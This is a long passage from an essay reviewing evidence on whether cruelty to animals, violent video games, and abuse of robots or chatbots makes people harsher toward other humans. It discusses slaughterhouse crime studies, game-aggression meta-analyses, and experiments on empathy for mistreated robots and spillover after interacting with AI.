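It is hard to separate the effects of cruelty from the character of cruel people, because they choose to be cruel. Slaughterhouse workers, by contrast, hurt animals because it is their job. If killing for a living hardens people, as Kant thought it hardened butchers, places with many slaughterhouse workers might have more violent crime. Upton Sinclair suggested as much in *The Jungle*, his 1905 novel about the Chicago stockyards, where men who cracked the heads of animals all day went on to do the same to their friends and families.

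Fitzgerald, Kalof and Dietz (2009), in *Slaughterhouses and Increased Crime Rates*, tested Sinclair's idea with data from 581 rural American counties from 1994 to 2002. For each county and year, they compared the number of slaughterhouse workers with the numbers of arrests and reported crimes. They looked at changes within each county, so lasting differences between counties, such as location and history, could not explain the results. They also adjusted for unemployment, poverty, migration and the number of young men.

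Slaughterhouse work involves killing animals, but it also differs from other work in being badly paid, repetitive and dangerous, and in attracting many immigrants. Fitzgerald and colleagues therefore compared slaughterhouses with five industries that share some of these features but work with inanimate materials: iron and steel forging, truck trailer manufacturing, metal stamping for cars, sign making and industrial laundering.

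Having more slaughterhouse workers was associated with more crime. With other variables at their averages, their model predicts that a county without slaughterhouse workers would score 69.3 on an index of arrests and 115.4 on an index of reported crimes. Adding an average-sized slaughterhouse, with 175 workers, raises these scores to 71.6 and 120.1, increases of about 3 and 4 per cent. Both scores more than double with 7,500 workers, the highest number in the data, but the average county had about 64, so the estimated effect is small for most counties.

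None of the five comparison industries had a statistically significant effect on either index, and the team concluded that there is something special about slaughterhouse work. This conclusion is too strong, because the lack of significance doesn't establish that these industries have no effect, or a smaller one than slaughterhouses. For reported crimes, the estimated effect of each additional worker in truck trailer manufacturing was about twice that of each slaughterhouse worker, but it was too uncertain to be significant. For arrests, the estimate for industrial laundering was more than six times as large as the one for slaughterhouses, but it was also too uncertain.

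The results for particular crimes are mixed. Between 1994 and 1997, higher slaughterhouse employment was associated with more arrests overall and more arrests for violent crimes, but not with more arrests for rape. Over the whole period from 1994 to 2002, the pattern was reversed, with significant increases in arrests for rape and other sex offences instead. Fitzgerald and colleagues attribute this to a change in the official statistics, which from 1998 included many tiny establishments that slaughter animals for their owners. They may be right, but other results are also hard to interpret. Over the whole period, arrests for rape rose with slaughterhouse employment while reports of rape fell, which could mean that the police were solving more cases rather than that there were more rapes. Arrests for offences against the family also fell as slaughterhouse employment rose. With 11 kinds of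 arrest or report and two periods, chance alone would probably make one or two results look significant.

County figures also cannot show who committed the crimes. The culprits might be slaughterhouse workers, their unemployed neighbours, or men who came to town looking for work and did not find it. Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not support conclusions about individual workers. A growing town may also hire more police, who can make more arrests.

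### Later studies of slaughterhouse towns

Jacques (2015), in *The Slaughterhouse, Social Disorganization, And Violent Crime In Rural Communities*, found that counties with a slaughterhouse had higher total arrest rates than counties without one, as well as higher arrest rates for rape and for offences against the family. The finding on rape agrees with the earlier study, but the finding on family offences contradicts it. Jacques used data only from 2000, so the study compares different places and can't show what happens when a slaughterhouse opens.

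*The Psychological Impact of Slaughterhouse Employment*, a systematic review of 14 studies, found only these two on crime. According to the review, neither found a significant link with murder or aggravated assault over the period they both cover. If killing animals makes people violent, assault is the crime one would most expect to increase.

Economists have found different results. A study of rural counties in 12 Midwestern states between 1990 and 2000 found no evidence that growth in meatpacking and processing changed the growth of crime. The researchers also checked whether companies had put their plants in places that were already unusual. But their measure included meat processing as well as slaughter, which might have diluted any effect of slaughter.

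The strongest design so far comes from Colombia, where a sanitary reform in 2007 led to the closure of more than 400 slaughterhouses at different times. They closed because of hygiene, not local crime, so *Slaughterhouse Closures and Reduced Crime Rates* (2025) treats the closures as something close to an experiment. It compares changes in crime in municipalities that lost all their slaughterhouses with changes elsewhere over the same period. Assaults and thefts fell significantly where the slaughterhouses had closed, and stayed lower.

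This is better evidence of cause than either American study, because crime fell when the slaughterhouses closed and the government had not chosen the locations for their crime rates. But the closures ended jobs as well as killing, and the paper treats economic displacement as a possible explanation alongside the effects of killing. For instance, if young men moved away when the jobs disappeared, assaults would fall even if no one became less violent. The fall in thefts fits an economic explanation at least as well as a psychological one.

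Fitzgerald and colleagues wanted to compare slaughterhouses with farm work but lacked the data. Charlton, James and Smith later studied American counties month by month from 1990 to 2016 and found that crime rates per resident were lower when more people were picking fruit and vegetables or doing similar seasonal work, though the evidence that the number of crimes was also lower was weaker. Hard, badly paid rural work apparently need not raise crime. This doesn't show that killing animals is what makes slaughterhouses different, because pickers work outdoors for a season, while slaughterhouse workers stand at a production line all year.

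### What this means for separability

Carruthers claims that indifference to animal suffering need not spread to human suffering. This separability is almost certainly possible. Even on the least favourable estimates, a slaughterhouse with 175 workers adds only a few per cent to local crime, so most of its workers presumably hurt no one. But Carruthers uses the claim to reassure us that slaughterhouse work poses no danger to people, which would require the claim to hold for nearly every worker.

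Interviews with slaughterhouse workers suggest that the hardness they develop at work does not stay there. In *Slaughtering for a living*, one slaughterer says that if someone provokes him even slightly, "the fists swing". Another says that he can kick the dog or the cat if he likes, "because I kill cattle every day". A third describes feeling shame on the first day, after which the work "just goes like that". These are a few men's accounts of themselves, but they are close to what Kant predicted. Carruthers can reply that the second man's hardness towards pets does not show that he has become hard towards people.

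Nik Taylor of Flinders University and colleagues used questionnaires to measure attitudes to animals and tendencies to aggression in 67 Australian farmers and meatworkers. Food Magazine's *Meatworkers, especially women, prone to violence* reported that the meatworkers scored higher on aggression than the general community, while the farmers scored lower. The farmers' scores support Carruthers, since farmers raise animals for slaughter and do painful things to them. But farmers also look after the animals for months or years, which may preserve their sympathy.

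Within the slaughterhouse, people who handled carcasses scored highest for aggression, followed by those on the kill floor. If killing hardened people, one would expect the kill floor workers to score higher. The sample was too small to support a firm conclusion, but the result is a reason not to assume that killing causes whatever is wrong with slaughterhouse workers. Another study in *The Psychological Impact of Slaughterhouse Employment* found slaughterhouse workers angrier and more hostile than both office workers and butchers. Today's butchers mostly cut up animals that someone else has killed, so they are a poor test of what Kant and Nozick said about butchers.

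None of this establishes that slaughterhouse work causes aggression, according to the review. Slaughterhouses offer low-skilled work in poor areas, and a man with a criminal record may be unable to find another job. Workers may therefore have been aggressive before they were hired. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a study that followed workers from before their first day.

Even if slaughterhouse work does make some people violent, it may not do so by making them indifferent. The studies in the review consistently found that slaughterhouse workers had worse mental health than comparison groups, and reported high rates of depression and anxiety. New slaughterers described shock, guilt and nightmares after their first kill. People who suffer like this have not stopped caring about animals. They may drink or lash out at home because they still care and have to kill anyway,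 much as some soldiers do after a war. If so, separability would still hold as a claim about indifference, but Carruthers' defence of the work would be weaker, because the work would still endanger other people. The agents in his contract care about assaults whatever their cause, so they would have a reason to want fewer such jobs without granting pigs any moral standing.

The same possibility makes butchers an even harder case for Kant, because a rule against cruelty does not help a worker who has been damaged by the killing itself.

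### Violent video games in the laboratory

Experiments on violent games can randomly assign people to behave violently, which studies of animal cruelty cannot do. In a well-known experiment from 2000, the psychologists Craig Anderson and Karen Dill had American students play either *Wolfenstein 3D*, in which the player shoots guards, or *Myst*, a slow puzzle game. The students then played what they thought was a reaction-time contest against another student. Before each round, they set the noise that their opponent would hear on losing. There was no opponent, and the computer decided who won. The researchers treated louder or longer noise as a sign of greater aggression. Students who had played *Wolfenstein 3D* gave longer blasts after losing a round than those who had played *Myst*.

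Participants were randomly assigned to a game, so a shared trait such as low empathy can't explain the difference. They believe that the blasts annoy a real person, which is relevant to spillover. But the rules invite the blasts and let the supposed opponent return them, so a long blast may express competitiveness more than cruelty. The blasts also come minutes after the game, so they aren't evidence that playing has any lasting effect on character.

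The task also has a statistical problem, because researchers can score it in many ways. They can analyse the loudness or length of the noise, and they can use the first round only, the average of all rounds, or the rounds after a loss. The German psychologist Malte Elson counted more than 150 scoring methods in about 130 publications. A researcher who tries several and reports only the one that gave a positive result will find effects that aren't there, so many researchers now preregister their studies, publishing their analysis plan before they see the data.

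### How large the effects are

Researchers usually express the link between games and aggression as a correlation, which runs from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. In 2010 Anderson and colleagues combined studies with more than 130,000 participants and found a correlation of about 0.19 between violent games and aggressive behaviour. If half of all young people played a lot of violent games and half were more aggressive than is typical, a correlation of 0.2 would put about 60 per cent of the heavy players in the more aggressive half, compared with 40 per cent of the others.

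Joseph Hilgard and colleagues reanalysed the experiments in 2017 and concluded that the effect on behaviour was probably much smaller. Journals had been more willing to publish studies that found an effect, so the published record exaggerated it.

Studies that follow players over time matter more to the brutalization argument than laboratory tests using noise blasts. Anna Prescott and colleagues combined 24 such long-term studies in 2018, with more than 17,000 participants. Young people who played violent games became slightly more physically aggressive than their earlier behaviour would have predicted. The standardised effect, which is roughly comparable to a correlation, was about 0.11, or about 0.08 after adjustment for other differences. Aaron Drummond and colleagues combined 28 studies in 2020 and found a correlation of about 0.06, with a smaller one in the better studies. With a correlation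 of 0.06, about 53 per cent of heavy players would be in the more aggressive half, compared with 50 per cent if there were no relationship, a difference too small for a parent or teacher to notice.

The two teams disagreed more about how to interpret these numbers than about the numbers themselves. A very small effect on each of many millions of players could add up to a lot of shoving in playgrounds. But modest flaws in the studies could account for all of an effect this small. For example, inattentive parenting may lead a child both to play forbidden games and to get into fights.

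Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein found no relationship between playing violent games and aggressive behaviour in a preregistered survey of about 1,000 British teenagers, published in 2019. They used official ratings to decide which games were violent and asked parents, not the players, about aggression. In another 2019 study, Simone Kühn and colleagues asked one group of adults to play *Grand Theft Auto V*, a very violent game, every day for two months, while others played a peaceful game or none. The violent game made no meaningful difference to measures of aggression or empathy. With fewer than 100 people, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but it is closer to what Kant had in mind than experiments with noise blasts, because it lasted long enough for a feeling to weaken.

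### The American Psychological Association's resolution

In 2020 the American Psychological Association (APA), the main professional body for US psychologists, revised its official statement on violent games. Flattery quotes its summary, which associates such games with more aggressive behaviour, feelings and thoughts, and with "decreases in prosocial behavior, empathy, and moral engagement". The APA gave yelling and pushing as examples of such aggression. It said there was not enough evidence to link the games to serious violence and warned against blaming them for mass shootings.

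Critics thought even this was overstated. In the same year, Christopher Ferguson and two colleagues re-examined the studies behind an earlier version of the APA's statement. They found negligible relationships between violent games and aggressive or helpful behaviour, and suggested that poor methods and researchers' expectations had inflated the results. They found a stronger relationship with desensitisation, meaning a weaker reaction to violence.

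That last finding would fit Kant's claim that repetition dulls a feeling, but count against his claim that dulled feeling changes how people treat each other. On the disposition reading of his argument, the dulling is bad even if behavior doesn't change. But someone who reacts less to violent pictures has not necessarily lost any sympathy for people.

Sweeney uses the research on games as a warning. After several school shootings in the United States in the 1990s, nearly 200 articles linked the killings to shooting games, but few mentioned that many of the killers had felt isolated at school and suffered from depression. She cites evidence that young people who play video games, including violent ones, are on average closer to their families, more positive about school and in better mental health than those who don't, so she thinks a ban might do harm. Her own warning about correlation applies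 here too, because happy children with friends may be more likely to play games.

Flattery replies that the absence of proof is unsurprising, because no ethics committee would let researchers give people violent games for months to see whether they assaulted anyone. He also argues that an effect on minor aggression makes an effect on violence more likely. Both points are fair, but the second depends on the effect on minor aggression, which has shrunk as methods have improved.

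### Which comparison suits robots

A robot that whimpers when someone kicks it resembles a dog in having a body, which the person has to kick with his own foot. It also resembles a video game character, because it feels nothing and the person knows this.

Flattery thinks the body matters more, because a robot in the same room seems more alive than a figure on a screen. He therefore considers the research on animal cruelty the better guide, and takes it as suggestive evidence that abusing robots would lead to violence against people. He allows that the difference might disappear if virtual reality became convincing enough.

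Sweeney thinks the belief matters more. A player who pulls out an opponent's organs in *Mortal Kombat* knows that there is no pain, just as a man who kicks a robot does. She also quotes the philosopher Marcus Schulzke, who compares violent games to *Guitar Hero*, in which players press coloured buttons on a plastic guitar. Mastering the game doesn't make a real guitar any easier to play. However, this comparison concerns skill, which kicking someone doesn't require, and Kant was worried about feeling.

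The studies of animal cruelty support Flattery less than he supposes, even if he is right about the body. Their best explanation is that people who are willing to cause suffering cause it to both animals and humans. Torturing a dog shows this willingness, but smashing a robot doesn't if the person is sure that it can't suffer. By Gullone's definition of abuse, that person lacks the intention that makes cruelty to animals a sign of danger. The correlation between cruelty to animals and violence towards humans may therefore not extend to robots at all. It would extend to them more easily if researchers had shown that the mere sight and sound of an animal's pain makes the person hitting it more violent, but they have not shown this.

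Games are also an imperfect comparison. A player shoots because the game requires and rewards it, and his attention is on winning. Someone who torments a robot dinosaur has no such purpose, and may be doing it to hear it cry. The closest equivalent would be a player who abandons the mission and spends an hour torturing a harmless character, and we can learn nothing about him from averages over all players.

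Slaughterhouse workers, who deal with real bodies and real suffering for years, offer a rough comparison. If their work adds only a few per cent to local crime, possibly for reasons unconnected with the killing, it would be surprising if kicking a robot now and then did more. However, the workers have a reason for what they do. On Kant's view, kicking a robot for fun could be more corrupting because it lacks such a reason, and no study of slaughterhouses or games can test that.

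## Laboratory studies of how people react to robot abuse

Flattery and Sweeney disagree about whether abusing robots makes people crueller, but both accept that people can pity a robot they know is a machine. Laboratory studies of robot abuse have mostly tested whether people feel this pity. They also show which robots arouse it, how strong it is, and how much it affects what people do.

### Videos of torture and pictures of pain

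Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2012), in *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot*, showed about 40 volunteers two videos of Pleo, the robot dinosaur from Darling's workshop. In one, a person treated the robot kindly, and in the other, a person tortured it. The torture video raised the volunteers' physiological arousal, and they reported more negative feelings after it, as well as concern for the robot. Some volunteers had spent ten minutes with a Pleo beforehand, but this made no difference. People apparently don't need to have spent time with a robot to feel sorry for it. Spending time with it might still make them less willing to attack it, but the study did not test this.

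People may dislike watching rough treatment of anything, so the team's next experiments added comparisons. Bushwick's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots* describes videos in which a person appeared to torture or coddle a human being dressed in green, a small green robot or a green box. Viewers had a definite emotional response to the treatment of the robot. The team also scanned the brains of 14 people, and Smithsonian Magazine's *Neuroscience Explores Why Humans Feel Empathy for Robots* reported that the patterns of brain activity were the same for the robot as for the human. However, *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, a review of such research by Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), notes that the brain responds significantly more strongly when the victim is human.

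Suzuki, Galli and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography*, recorded electrical activity in the brains of 15 adults as they looked at pictures of human and robot hands, some with a knife cutting a finger. An early part of the brain's response was larger for the painful pictures only when the hand was human, though this difference between human and robot hands fell just short of statistical significance. A later part was larger for the painful pictures for both kinds of hand.

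These samples are very small, and a larger study was inconclusive. Chin, Haring and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain*, showed 39 students human and robot faces, some with a needle piercing them, and measured blood flow at the front of the brain. They found no difference between responses to humans and robots, but also none between responses to faces with and without needles, so the result can't show that people feel equal empathy for humans and robots. The students rated the human faces as feeling more pain.

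Chin and colleagues did find a link with "personal distress", a tendency to become anxious when others are in trouble. At one measurement point on the forehead, students with more of this tendency responded more strongly to the needle pictures, whether the face was human or robotic. Such distress differs somewhat from the sympathy Kant wanted people to preserve, because someone upset by a robot's apparent pain may only want to stop seeing it, and can do so by looking away.

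### Spiders, walkers and humanoids

Some robots arouse much more pity than others. In 2009, for *Feeling with a robot*, Laurel Riek and colleagues showed people 30-second film clips of someone shouting at or pushing various robots, from a vacuum cleaner to an adult-sized android called Alice. They asked viewers how sorry they felt for each robot and which one they would save in an earthquake. Viewers felt more for the robots that looked human.

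Yang and colleagues studied the same question with a wider set of measures. They recruited 201 people online and randomly assigned each to watch one of three videos, all about 35 seconds long. In one, a person tears the legs off a spider-like robot one by one. In another, people kick and push a two-legged robot until it falls. In the third, people hit, shove and taunt a humanoid robot.

The average anger score was 3.04 among people who saw the spider, 4.19 for the two-legged robot and 4.12 for the humanoid. Guilt followed a similar pattern, but only the two-legged robot clearly differed from the spider. Software also used viewers' webcams to count brief facial expressions of anger. It detected almost none for the spider and the humanoid, and an average of 0.42 per person for the two-legged robot, which means that more than half of that robot's viewers showed none.

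The two-legged robot was also the one viewers found creepiest. According to the "uncanny valley" hypothesis, people recoil from machines that look almost human. Yang and colleagues had wondered whether this discomfort would suppress concern for the robot, but they found no sign that it did.

It is less clear whether the robots' appearance explains the differences in anger. The videos showed a different kind of abuse for each robot, and pulling legs off a machine could be mistaken for a test of how well it copes with damage, as it was by several viewers. Kicking and laughing look like bullying whatever the target. A better experiment would show the same abuse of each robot and include videos of each without abuse, since some robots may irritate people just by the way they move.

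The viewers also answered questions in their own words. One who watched the spider lose its legs wrote, "I did irrationally feel bad for it." Those who saw the more humanlike robots often condemned the people in the video. One asked, "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" Others predicted that someone who mistreats a robot will eventually mistreat an animal or a person. Ordinary people thus reach both the character argument and the brutalization argument on their own. This helps explain why the arguments are popular, but the viewers had no more evidence about the effects of abusing robots than Darling did.

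Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, analysed what appear to be the same 201 people, so the two papers count as one study. To test whether moral outlook made a difference, they used moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They split the sample in half by how far each person put care and fairness above the other three. The type of robot again affected anger, but they found no significant evidence that this effect differed between the halves. The clearest difference was that the half that gave care and fairness more priority was more willing to be physically close to the robot.

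Yang and colleagues conclude from the written answers that a robot's appearance determines whether people care about it, while people's moral outlook shapes how they reason about it. People who gave more weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity tended to judge the abuser's character or appeal to property rights. Even among them, about 40 per cent of those who saw a humanlike robot favoured some legal protection. The other participants more often said that robots might deserve protection if they became sentient. The conclusion about reasoning is plausible, but it rests on the researchers' interpretation of the answers rather than a statistical test.

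### The same kick for a human and a robot

Researchers can gauge how seriously people take robot abuse by comparing it with abuse of a human. Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, made this comparison with footage from Corridor Digital. The video company had filmed people abusing an actor and then replaced him with a computer-generated robot that copied his movements. Some participants watched 14 clips with the actor, and others watched the same 14 with the robot. The abuse ranged from insults to shooting.

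Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale, on which 2 meant "unacceptable" and 3 meant "frowned upon". The average was 2.40 when the victim was human and 2.53 when it was a robot, a difference that was not statistically significant. Bartneck and Keijsers concluded that participants considered it as immoral to mistreat a robot as to abuse a human.

The data do not establish this surprising claim. The analysis covers only 127 of the 166 participants, because the researchers excluded those who thought the clips unrealistic or had already seen them. With everyone included, the gap widened slightly and came closer to significance, with participants rating robot abuse as more acceptable. Each participant also saw only one kind of victim, and a person can call both kicking a robot and kicking a man "unacceptable" without thinking them equally bad. When Yang and colleagues asked people to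 compare abusing a robot with abusing an animal, many of those who had watched the spider said that abusing an animal would be far worse.

Bartneck and Keijsers also did not tell participants whether the robot could feel. Some participants may have been unsure, whereas Flattery's dispute with Sweeney concerns people who are sure that a robot cannot feel.

In two other clips, the victim fought back. Participants found this more acceptable when the victim was human (3.74) than when it was a robot (2.99). Bartneck and Keijsers suggest that people may think robots deserve protection from harm but have no right to defend themselves, which resembles a common attitude to animals.

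### Asking people to do the harm

Disapproving of someone in a video is easy, so other researchers have asked people to mistreat a robot themselves. In 2005 Christoph Bartneck and colleagues repeated a famous experiment in which the psychologist Stanley Milgram told people to give a learner increasingly strong electric shocks for mistakes. They used a robot as the learner instead of an actor pretending to be in pain. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) report in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* that every participant went up to the maximum of 450 volts.

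Bartneck's team also had people destroy small, cheap robots with a hammer, and tested how readily people would switch a robot off. Yang and colleagues report that a robot's apparent intelligence affected how destructively people behaved, and that people were less willing to turn off a robot that seemed intelligent and agreeable. But participants in the hammer experiments were following explicit instructions, and Bartneck and Keijsers later acknowledged that they may have measured obedience in these experiments.

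Most people obey, so researchers often measure how long they hesitate first. Kate Darling, Palash Nandy and Cynthia Breazeal did this in 2015 by asking people to hit a small, insect-shaped robot with a mallet. *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* summarises their main result, which was that participants hesitated longer if they had read a story about the robot's preferences and experiences than if they had read nothing. People who scored high on concern for others also hesitated longer.

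This is the controlled comparison that the Pleo workshop lacked. The robot cost the same with and without the story, so its price can't easily explain the result. But the story might have worked in some way other than by arousing pity, for instance by suggesting that the researchers valued the robot.

Riddoch and Cross (2021), in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, interviewed people to find out what hesitation to hit a robot means. Their participants spent about ten minutes with Pepper, a humanoid robot 120 centimetres tall, drawing it, watching it do tai chi and telling it what to add to a shopping list. Later an experimenter gave each of them safety goggles and a metal mallet and told them to hit Pepper hard on the head. Anyone who stood up to do so was stopped before the blow and interviewed.

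Of the 65 people interviewed, all but three had agreed to hit the robot, Pepper, and 44 had not protested at all. Their conduct suggested more indifference than many of them reported. Thirty-seven said they had not wanted to hit it and did so because they thought the experiment required it. Some compared it to hitting a child or a puppy, and 16 said they felt some connection with the robot. Others felt nothing, and seven had used the pause to work out how to do the most damage.

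The reasons for hesitating were just as mixed. Thirty people had needed time to take in the strange request, and 18 were distracted by the mallet, which was heavier than they expected. Twenty-five worried about the cost of the robot, although the experimenter had said that it would break in a way that was easy to repair. The length of a pause is therefore poor evidence, by itself, of whether someone felt empathy for the robot.

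### A robot that begs

In *When a feature becomes a bug* (2026), Hromatko, Tonković and colleagues asked 519 people to imagine that the maker of their home robot had found a defect and wanted them to reset the robot, which would erase its memories. The defect might be trivial or endanger the household. In the scenario, the robot begged them not to do it and reminded them of their time together. To separate feelings from decisions, the researchers had participants rate from 0 to 10 both how uncomfortable resetting the robot would make them and how willing they would be to do it.

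People with more empathy expected more discomfort, by about 1.2 points for each additional point on the four-point empathy scale. But empathy did not predict how willing they were to reset the robot. Willingness was high, averaging roughly 8 out of 10, to judge from the published statistics. People who tended to see human qualities in animals, machines and natural objects were less willing, though this tendency accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation in willingness.

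The robot's face, which ranged from fully human to plainly mechanical, made no significant difference to the decision. This seems to conflict with Riek's and Yang's findings, but their robots did not plead in words. A robot that talks about shared memories may seem human enough whatever it looks like. The experiment can't confirm this, because the robot begged in every version. The robot was also imaginary, and people had a good reason to refuse its plea, since most would put their family's safety before a machine's memories.

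### An AI player left out of a game

The victim in an experiment at Imperial College London was a virtual agent with no body. Zhou, Porat and Van Zalk (2024), in *Humans mindlessly treat AI virtual agents as social beings*, had 244 people play Cyberball, an online game in which players throw a ball to one another. Each participant played with an AI agent and another human. In some games the other human threw the ball to the agent a fair number of times, and in others only to the participant.

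When the human left the agent out, participants tended to compensate by throwing it the ball more often, as people do for an excluded human. They also felt more sympathy for it. *Humans protect AI bots from playtime exclusion, finds Imperial study* (Brogan) reports that they did this although they knew the agent was virtual. The effect was weaker among younger participants, who may be more used to such agents.

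In this study, unlike most of the research on robots, people treated a machine well without anyone telling them to. But throwing a ball to the agent required no sacrifice, and leaving a player out is much milder than torture. The participants also did not think worse of the human who excluded the agent, whereas people usually do when the excluded player is human. Zhou and colleagues infer that people follow the rule of including others automatically, without believing on reflection that the agent is comparable to a person. That fits Flattery's view that moral reactions can occur without a corresponding belief, but fits less well with the idea that people generally see bad character in someone who mistreats a machine.

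### Why pity is not enough

The Kantian version of the brutalization argument works only if people feel something for robots, since otherwise they would have no sympathy to override. The experiments make it likely that many people do, though less strongly than for human beings. People may also react more strongly to a robot in front of them than to a video. Bartneck and Keijsers cite an analysis of earlier research that found stronger responses to physical robots than to virtual agents, although some studies have found no difference.

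Strong pity could also make robot abuse less of a danger. Most people who feel it will leave robots alone unless they have a reason not to, and those who torment robots for fun may have felt the least pity to begin with. The 37 reluctant participants in Riddoch and Cross's study come closest to the people Flattery has in mind, but they thought they were helping with research, and they never struck the robot.

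Flattery's premise also concerns regular mistreatment, whereas these studies recorded reactions in a single session, often to a robot that people had never seen before. Rosenthal-von der Pütten, quoted in *Humans feel empathy for robots*, said of robots in rehabilitation that the initial excitement of a new technology wears off, and pity may wear off too. A Kantian could describe this as the dulling of sympathy that Kant feared, while Sweeney could say that people had simply learned that nothing was suffering. To tell which is right, researchers would have to measure how people respond to another person's pain before and after weeks of mistreating a robot, and compare them with people who had treated one normally for the same period. Sweeney's explanation would be favoured if only the response to the robot had faded.

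## Experiments on how people treat humans afterwards

To test the brutalization argument for robots directly, researchers would randomly assign people either to mistreat a robot or AI system or to use it normally. Each participant would later meet someone in a situation that let them be kind or unkind. Random assignment would keep callous people from gathering in one group, as they do in studies of animal cruelty. The other person would not know the participant's group, because someone who knew that a participant had abused the robot might be colder to them and provoke unkindness. The abuse would have to be regular, as in Flattery's premise, and the researchers would need to wait before measuring its effects, because a person who has just been shouting may be unkind only because they are still worked up.

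Such an experiment would be easier to run with robots than with animals, but no published experiment appears to meet all these conditions. Since Flattery's paper first appeared in 2023, researchers have published several experiments in which people encounter a machine and then deal with other people or make decisions about them. In the one closest to a direct test, people scolded ChatGPT.

### Blaming ChatGPT and then writing to a subordinate

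In *How Human is AI?*, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) randomly assigned Americans who supervised others at work to four groups. Participants used ChatGPT to draft a public statement for a toy company whose product had caused health complaints, and then asked it whether the company should warn customers if a warning might ruin the business. After ChatGPT's first answer, each group had to use a different tone when asking for improvements. One group expressed anger, another told ChatGPT that it should be ashamed of its answers, a third encouraged it to feel proud, and the fourth stayed neutral.

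The participants then read an email from an imaginary subordinate, Jamie, who admitted forgetting a critical testing step before a product's release. They had five minutes to write the reply they would really send, without help from AI. To catch anyone who pasted the instructions into a chatbot, the researchers hid an instruction in white text to use the word "oblivious" and discarded 19 replies that contained it. Two raters who did not know which group each participant was in scored 151 emails on scales from 1 to 5.

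Emails by people who had shamed ChatGPT averaged 2.21 for negative emotion, compared with 1.38 for those by people who had praised it. They were also more hostile (2.08 against 1.21) and more disappointed (2.78 against 1.61). The gap in negative emotion is about 0.7 of a standard deviation, which is large for a few minutes of typing. Even so, the harsher emails scored nearer "not at all" than "very much".

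Bernays and colleagues conclude that the tone people use with AI carries over to other people, but the only significant differences they report are between those who blamed ChatGPT and those who praised it. Blaming may have made people harsher, or praising may have made them kinder. The brutalization argument depends on blame making people harsher than ordinary use does, and the comparison with the neutral group did not establish this. The groups averaged fewer than 40 emails each, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. If hostility to a machine spreads to people, it is also odd that the group who expressed anger did not stand out.

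The email task also closely resembled what came before it. People who had just told ChatGPT to be ashamed of poor work had to respond to Jamie's poor work, so they may have reused a way of talking without feeling any less sympathy for Jamie. But a real Jamie would still have received the unpleasant email, so a habit of speech could matter even if it didn't reduce sympathy.

In *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (2024), 20 of 24 participants disapproved of being rude even to a rude robot, though half also found such rudeness understandable. One participant thought that anyone who did it often enough would probably start behaving that way in general, and another thought that people nearby would think less of the speaker. These are participants' opinions, and the study did not test whether being rude to robots changed how they treated people.

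### Games with bots and then with people

Economic games let researchers measure how people treat each other when money is at stake. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. A player who defects while expecting the other to cooperate is exploiting them.

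People seem more willing to exploit machines than other people. *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2024) found that players cooperated with AI partners 49 per cent of the time and with humans 52 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. But players who defected were more likely to be trying to exploit their partner when that partner was an AI. A Kantian would want to know how these players treat people afterwards.

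Harrell and Traeger (2025) tested whether playing with a bot affects how people later treat a human, in two preregistered experiments with 4,171 participants who made more than 83,000 decisions. They told some participants that they were playing with a bot and others that they were playing with a human, then later gave them a new human partner. People cooperated less with bots, and those who had played with a bot also cooperated less with the new person. The first partner's behavior also mattered, whether that partner was a bot or a human.

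This is the best evidence that dealing with a machine can make people treat a stranger worse, because the sample was large and the stranger had done nothing to deserve it. But the study compared playing with a bot to playing with a human, so we can't tell whether people who treated a bot badly went on to behave worse than otherwise similar people who treated one well. Withholding cooperation from a bot might start a habit, which would be a mild form of what Kant feared. Or playing with a bot might make the whole game feel less like dealing with people, however the player treated the bot. Researchers could test this by telling some participants to exploit a bot and others to cooperate with it, then giving them all a human partner.

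A smaller experiment found no spillover. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) put 236 people into groups of three humans and one bot, and labelled the bot as either a human or an AI. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared account. The experimenters multiplied the total by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players, so the group gained from each token contributed but the contributor got back only 0.375 of it. Participants then played one round of a prisoner's dilemma with a member of their old group.

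People who had contributed more in the first game were more likely to cooperate in the second, but labelling the fourth player an AI made no detectable difference to their cooperation. This is compatible with Harrell and Traeger's result, because participants in the group game saw only the total contribution, so they could not single out the AI for worse treatment, and most of the other players were human. Mutzner and colleagues showed statistically that the label changed contributions in the first game by less than 5 tokens, but they did not run the same test on cooperation in the second game, so the label could still have had a modest effect there.

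The wider research on cooperation is just as mixed. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, reports that AI does not consistently erode or strengthen cooperation. Some artificial agents even reduce people's favouritism towards their own group. Two randomized experiments in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) found that exposure to AI changed the language that human teammates shared, what they paid attention to and how cohesive they were. Spillover from machines to human relationships can evidently happen without abuse, so a change in how people treat each other after using AI is not enough to support Kant's explanation.

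### Three weeks with a companion chatbot

All these effects appeared soon after people used the machine. Randomized trials of companion chatbots last longer, but their participants use the chatbots for conversation and nobody tells them to be cruel.

Guingrich and Graziano argued in *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* that whether AI is conscious is less of a concern than people seeing it as conscious, because this may affect how they treat one another. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), they then assigned 183 people either to chat with a companion chatbot or to play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on participants' social health or relationships.

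People who saw more human qualities in the chatbot said that talking to it had a greater impact on their dealings with family and friends. They also tended to want company more. The researchers did not assign anyone to see the chatbot as human, so people who want company may just notice or report more changes in their relationships. The finding gives some support to Sweeney's view that beliefs about a machine influence how it affects us, but the study did not test what happens to people who abuse one.

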